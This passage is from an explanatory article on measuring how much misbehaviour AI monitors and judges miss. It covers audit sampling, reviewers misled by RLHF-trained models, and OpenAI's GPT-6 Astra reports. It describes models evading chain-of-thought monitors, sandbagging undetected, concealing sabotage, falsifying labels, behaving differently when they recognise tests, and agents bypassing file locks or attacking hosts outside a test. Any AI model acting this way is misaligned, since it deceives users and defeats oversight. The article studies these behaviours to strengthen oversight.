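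Evasion creates such a mismatch because training has favoured manipulative replies that the judge scores low. Suppose that, in the evasion case, all the missed manipulation is in the lower-scoring nine tenths of unflagged replies. An auditor who trusts the judge takes 90 of 100 replies from the near-misses in the top tenth and only 10 from the rest. There is a 13% chance that none of those 10 is manipulative, although one in six unflagged replies is. Each manipulative reply that reviewers find among the 10 adds 9 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is about nine times that of a simple random sample of 100.

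Reading only the replies that scored just below the flagging threshold would be worse, because low-scoring replies would have no chance of selection and no weighting could correct for their absence. A company that checks its detector by reviewing only borderline cases has this problem, however many it reviews.

It is safer to form the groups with information that the judge's score does not reflect. The booking company could group replies by whether they followed a failed search, as recorded in the tool's log, or by a held-out detector's score. It should also draw part of the sample at random from all unflagged replies, in case its guess about where to look is wrong.

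Stratifying the sample, or dividing it into groups, gives a higher upper limit on the rate when the audit finds nothing. Under the rule that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose, each group gets its own upper limit, and the overall limit is their weighted average. If reviewers read 150 replies from each of two groups and all are harmless, the overall limit is 2.4%, compared with 1% for a single random sample of 300. Stratification suits a developer who expects to find some cases and wants to estimate their rate, while a plain random sample is better for showing that the rate is close to zero.

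### Two small audits

Two audits from 2026 were much smaller than these numbers require. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied hostile and coercive messages that people send to chatbots, not the chatbots' replies. They ran two detectors, a list of word patterns and OpenAI's moderation classifier, on 1.5 million messages from a public collection, and at least one detector flagged 4.96% of them. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and judged four to be mistreatment (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

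If the same share held across the collection, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of all messages, more than twice as many as they flagged. Even at the lower end of the interval, the missed cases would slightly outnumber the flagged ones, many of which were false alarms. But the 29 messages were the first in a list of 300 and came from one part of the data, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that they measured precision well but not the share of cases their detectors caught.

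Another of their checks shows that the top of a list can be misleading. In a sample of 223 messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged, a judge model found that 8.1% were really aimed at the chatbot. A researcher relabelled the first 22 and found that 23% were. The researcher and the judge agreed on all 22, so the difference came from the order of the list.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, checked judges of a different behaviour, coding agents doing more than the user asked. One judge looked for agents using a colleague's login, one for agents bypassing a lock on a file, and one for agents editing files when the user had only asked questions. For each judge, a human reviewer read ten cases: four the judge had flagged, three it had passed and three that were borderline. The reviewer did not know the judge's verdict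 or which model had acted, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set of cases.

On the first two judges' cases, the reviewer agreed with every verdict except two, where the transcript held too little evidence to decide. On the third judge's cases, the reviewer disagreed with three of ten, which put the judge's precision at 0.55 after weighting. All three disagreements arose because the written rule counted any edit to a file, but the reviewer had ignored edits that touched only comments or documents. Lim and Neo sided with the judge, which seems right given the rule's wording. A manipulation audit would produce many more such disputes, because the definition of manipulation leaves more to judgement.

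The weighted results implied that none of the three judges had missed a case. This is weak evidence, because even when three of the cases a judge passed are found to be clean, as many as 63% of the cases it passed could still be misses. Lim and Neo say they designed the check to reveal badly miscalibrated judges, and that ten cases per judge are too few to bound the error rate tightly.

### Manipulation that also fools the reviewers

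The main objection to human audits is that subtle manipulation may fool the reviewers as well as the judge. If the assistant was trained on users' approval, that training may have favoured replies that people, including reviewers, find unobjectionable.

Wen and colleagues provided early evidence for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models more convincing but not more accurate. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

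Similarly, few of the shoppers in a later paper, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, noticed hidden steering. Trained reviewers looking for manipulation should do better, but they may still miss some of it.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for manipulation that reviewers miss. If reviewers recognise each manipulative reply with a probability of at least $s$, the upper limit on the share of unflagged replies that are manipulative is divided by $s$. After 299 reviews that find no manipulation, the limit is 1% for perfect reviewers, 2% for reviewers who catch half of the manipulation and 10% for those who catch a tenth. Reviewers' false alarms can only make this limit more cautious.

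The company could estimate $s$ by mixing in replies it knows are manipulative, perhaps from a version of the assistant instructed to hide failed bookings, and counting how many the reviewers catch. But the planted replies may be easier to recognise than those that training produced, in which case the estimate of $s$ would be too high and the limit too low.

Reviewers can be much less accurate and still tell the two original scenarios apart. Under evasion, they would have to miss 94% of the unflagged manipulation before their count fell to what perfect reviewers would find after a real reduction. If they catch half, they will find about 8 cases in 100 replies under evasion and 0 or 1 after a real reduction. If they also wrongly label 5% of harmless replies as manipulative, the expected counts per 100 replies are about 12 under evasion and 5 or 6 after a real reduction. A sample of several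 hundred replies would still be enough to distinguish the two.

Comparing checkpoints is less safe, because training can change how easily people recognise the manipulation. In the booking example, the missed share under evasion is 4.9% at the early checkpoint and 16.7% at the later one. If reviewers caught 80% of the cases the judge missed at the early checkpoint but only 20% at the later one, they would find about 3.9 manipulative replies per hundred at first and 3.3 later. They would report a slight improvement although the missed share had more than tripled. A fall in reviewers' sensitivity therefore distorts an audit, just as a fall in the judge's sensitivity distorts the flag rate.

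### Giving reviewers more to go on

Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked under time pressure, so one remedy is to give reviewers more time. If two reviewers each spend twenty minutes per reply on 300 replies, they need 200 hours between them. That is a lot of work, but still modest for a company about to release an assistant to millions of people.

More context probably helps more, as the annotators' high agreement in *What People Choose Not to Say* suggests. Missing context is also easy to overlook. Zeng and colleagues stored only the first 600 characters of each message, and for 13% of the items their judge model labelled, the words that triggered the detector came after the cutoff.

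For the booking assistant, the most useful context is the tool's log. Reviewers can use it to check whether the search failed and whether the reply said so, which makes a smoothly written reply much less likely to mislead them. The log helps only with manipulation that conceals something recorded there. It would not help a reviewer decide whether a therapy assistant encouraged a dependent user.

The company could measure outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the text. For example, it could count how many customers abandon their plans after a failed search and compare checkpoints on the same mix of requests. If the later assistant has learned to talk people out of trips, that number should rise even if every reply looks innocent. But it would also rise if the assistant became more honest about failures and customers went to another site, so someone would still have to read a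 sample of the conversations. Outcomes also give little information about attempts at manipulation that did not work.

Finally, the company could show customers the log of the failed search and ask whether they would have made the same choice if they had known about it. Their answers bear directly on whether they gave informed agreement, which an outside reviewer can only guess at. However, customers may misremember or defend a decision they have already made, and many will not answer.

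Choi and colleagues' bounds for unaudited answers show how much non-response matters. Suppose the company contacts 100 randomly chosen customers, 40 reply, and 4 of those say they were misled. If the replies are taken at face value, the share of misled customers among the 100 could be from 4%, if none of the 60 who did not reply were misled, to 64%, if all of them were. The company can narrow this range by following up with the people who did not reply, but not by contacting more customers at the same response rate.

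## What deployed systems and developers' reports show

A detector can miss most of what it should catch even if nobody has optimised a model against it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found this in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The product was live, but the conversations came from a program that played customers in 34 kinds of scenario, such as cancelling an order or ordering for a large group.

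Human reviewers read the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls to establish the true defects, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In one batch they found nine patterns, of which the automatic checks had caught two, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the checks flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The release gate, which gave each conversation its final pass or fail, recorded zero failures across 220 conversations because it checked only whether the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. It never used the judge model's scores. The judge graded only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no category for a wrong cart or a skipped confirmation. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, of which 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation step, and it filed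 113 of those 114 under brand voice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detected the defects but the system around it discarded the information. But many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57%. If the two samples are comparable, nearly two thirds of the notes concerned conversations in which neither annotator saw a defect. Connecting the notes to the gate might therefore have raised the flag rate from far too low to too high.

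The 22% is also hard to interpret. Judging by the numbering, the first batch seems to have been part of the second, in which the gate flagged nothing. The two catches therefore probably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores.

Most of the missed defects were visible only across several messages. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with the cart to see the danger. The defects were mostly mistakes rather than manipulation.

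Zhang and colleagues report no training against the judge or the gate. A developer who measures a sensitivity of 20% after training therefore can't attribute it to evasion without knowing the sensitivity before training.

### Why the correction fails at zero flags

When a detector flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

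For any detector that does better than chance, the corrected estimate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. The correction would therefore give an estimate of no defects in the batch of 100 conversations, although reviewers had confirmed 23.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a zero flag rate cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without human data. The most useful human data would be a measurement of the gate's sensitivity. Zero flags in 100 conversations put the long-run flag rate below 3.0% with 95% confidence. If the gate caught 20% of defective conversations, the true rate would be below 15%. But if such a gate caught each defect independently, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of missing all 23. Its sensitivity to these defects must have been much lower, and was probably zero because it ignored the judge's scores. With zero sensitivity and perfect specificity,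 the formula gives $0/0$ and every true rate fits the data. A developer would be in the same position with a judge that a model had learned to evade completely.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate the true rate implied by a 10% flag rate from a detector this weak. With a sensitivity of 18% and perfect specificity, it would be $0.10/0.18 = 56\%$. With a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 95%, it would be $0.05/0.17 = 29\%$.

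They present this range as an illustration, and it depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They assumed the specificities, and at 90% the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. Their sensitivity of 22% is the share of recurring patterns that the checks caught, but the formula needs the share of defective outputs caught. The 22% is also very uncertain. With perfect specificity, the upper end of its interval would give a true rate of 18%, and the lower end would give an impossible 159%.

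### Fewer flags from a model that reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

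The flag counts come from a simulation that OpenAI describes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor rated each new turn's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

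Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Flags at severity 1 or 2, for behaviour such as overclaiming success, fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Because both models worked on the same tasks, a different mix of tasks cannot explain the fall. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for the reduction in serious flags is about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

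However, the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. If both models misbehaved equally often and false alarms were negligible, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious cases less than half as often as Sol's to produce these counts.

OpenAI tested monitorability on tasks where it could check what the model had done. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. On a set of health questions that tested whether a patient's opinion influenced the model, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion.

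None of those tests encouraged the model to hide anything. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors, but most of the evidence comes from adversarial evaluations in which the company instructed it to do so. In these evaluations, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes concealed sabotage. A purpose-built monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its chain of thought caught nearly all of the sabotage. Astra was also much better than Sol at following instructions about how to word its reasoning. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

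Even so, at least part of the fall in flags is probably a real reduction, because Astra also did better on tests that examine final messages or actions. The results below are for the highest reasoning setting, except those for workplace tasks:

| Test | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Built after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | Not telling the user that search was unavailable | 10 times Astra's rate | not given as a figure | not stated |
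| Coding reports | Misleading claims about the work done | 4 times Astra's rate | not given as a figure | not stated |
| Workplace tasks, default settings | Harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases | 8.0% | 3.0% | not stated |
| Warnings | Working around a restriction | 64% | 19% | yes |
| Blocked commands | Retrying or bypassing a refusal | 5% | 0% | yes |

The broken search tool resembles the booking assistant's failed lookup, and a tenfold difference there is encouraging. But the two tests that OpenAI identifies as built after training concern restrictions rather than deception, so the evidence on deception is less clearly independent of training.

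OpenAI does not describe the monitor in the simulation as held out. The company also monitors its training runs and says this helps it see where to improve alignment, so the monitor's findings may have influenced training even if its scores were never used in the reward. OpenAI's account of the simulation does not mention any human review of unflagged turns.

Such a review would take a lot of reading for serious misbehaviour. Another 39 missed cases would bring Astra up to Sol's count, but would be only about 0.07% of the unflagged turns. To rule out a share that high, reviewers would need to read about 4,200 random unflagged turns and find no cases. The milder behaviour, which includes misleading users about results, would be much easier to check. If its fall were entirely due to missed cases, reviewers should find about seven additional cases in every hundred unflagged turns.

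### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers want to preserve the chain of thought because monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, as OpenAI argued in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In September 2026 the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

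Hiding the assistant's reasoning from the grader removes a direct incentive to disguise that reasoning. Suppose the booking assistant reasons that it should hide a failed search because the customer will rate it better. If the grader reads this reasoning, it will score the reply lower than the same reply with innocent reasoning, so training will favour the innocent version even if the customer is misled either way. Both versions get the same score when the grader sees only the reply.

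The practice does not protect against flawed rewards like those that Yan and Hewitt studied, or against other indirect changes to the reasoning. Astra may be an example. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading Astra's chain of thought directly, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not found the cause, but as this control grew, Astra also got better at solving tasks without written reasoning.

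Selecting among runs or checkpoints can also put optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning. The Indian Express reports a further guideline that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. If developers measure recognition from the chain of thought and adjust a run until it passes, they have optimised against that measure, even if no grader sees the reasoning. The same could happen with monitorability scores. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that the first industry-wide capability threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep the checkpoints that score well on monitorability tests.

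Developers have also accidentally broken the rule against grading the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Anthropic's error with Claude Mythos Preview also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research adds that Opus 4.6 had a separate, smaller exposure near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that exposure, and Redwood argues that the company should have reworked its development process then. These disclosures do not establish that the affected models hide more.

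### When the model recognises the test

If a model recognises an evaluation and behaves better during it, the measured rate of manipulative outputs can be accurate for the test but too low for ordinary use. Even a detector with perfect sensitivity will flag few outputs, and reviewers will find nothing in the unflagged ones. A better detector therefore does not solve evaluation awareness, which is a different problem from evasion.

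In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In the later Codex simulation, evaluation awareness appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

Awareness at that level could not by itself halve the number of flags. If Astra suppressed all misbehaviour in the 9.6% of tasks where it voiced suspicion, and those tasks were otherwise typical, serious flags would fall by about a tenth. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check misses any awareness that the model does not write down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol. To test realism, OpenAI also had Sol pick the real trajectory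 from pairs of original and simulated ones. Sol picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

Apollo's own tests of Astra led to a more cautious conclusion. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra voiced evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

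Awareness of being tested might also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that no real system was at risk, the first figure would overstate how often it would attack in real use. The institute was still investigating this.

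### Comparing one release with the next

Even with accurate counts, comparing Sol and Astra could not show what caused a change. OpenAI altered the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning, among other things, and Astra is more capable and reasons more briefly. Any of these might have reduced misbehaviour, made it harder to detect, or both. To isolate the effect of pressure from a monitor, OpenAI would need a version of Astra trained without that pressure, and a measure of misbehaviour that does not depend on the monitor.

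Outsiders may soon learn more about how the monitors relate to training. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed with four independent assessors, including Apollo, in November 2026. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. It will have access to training checkpoints, records of training interventions and the behaviour that monitors flagged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even if that information supports Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.
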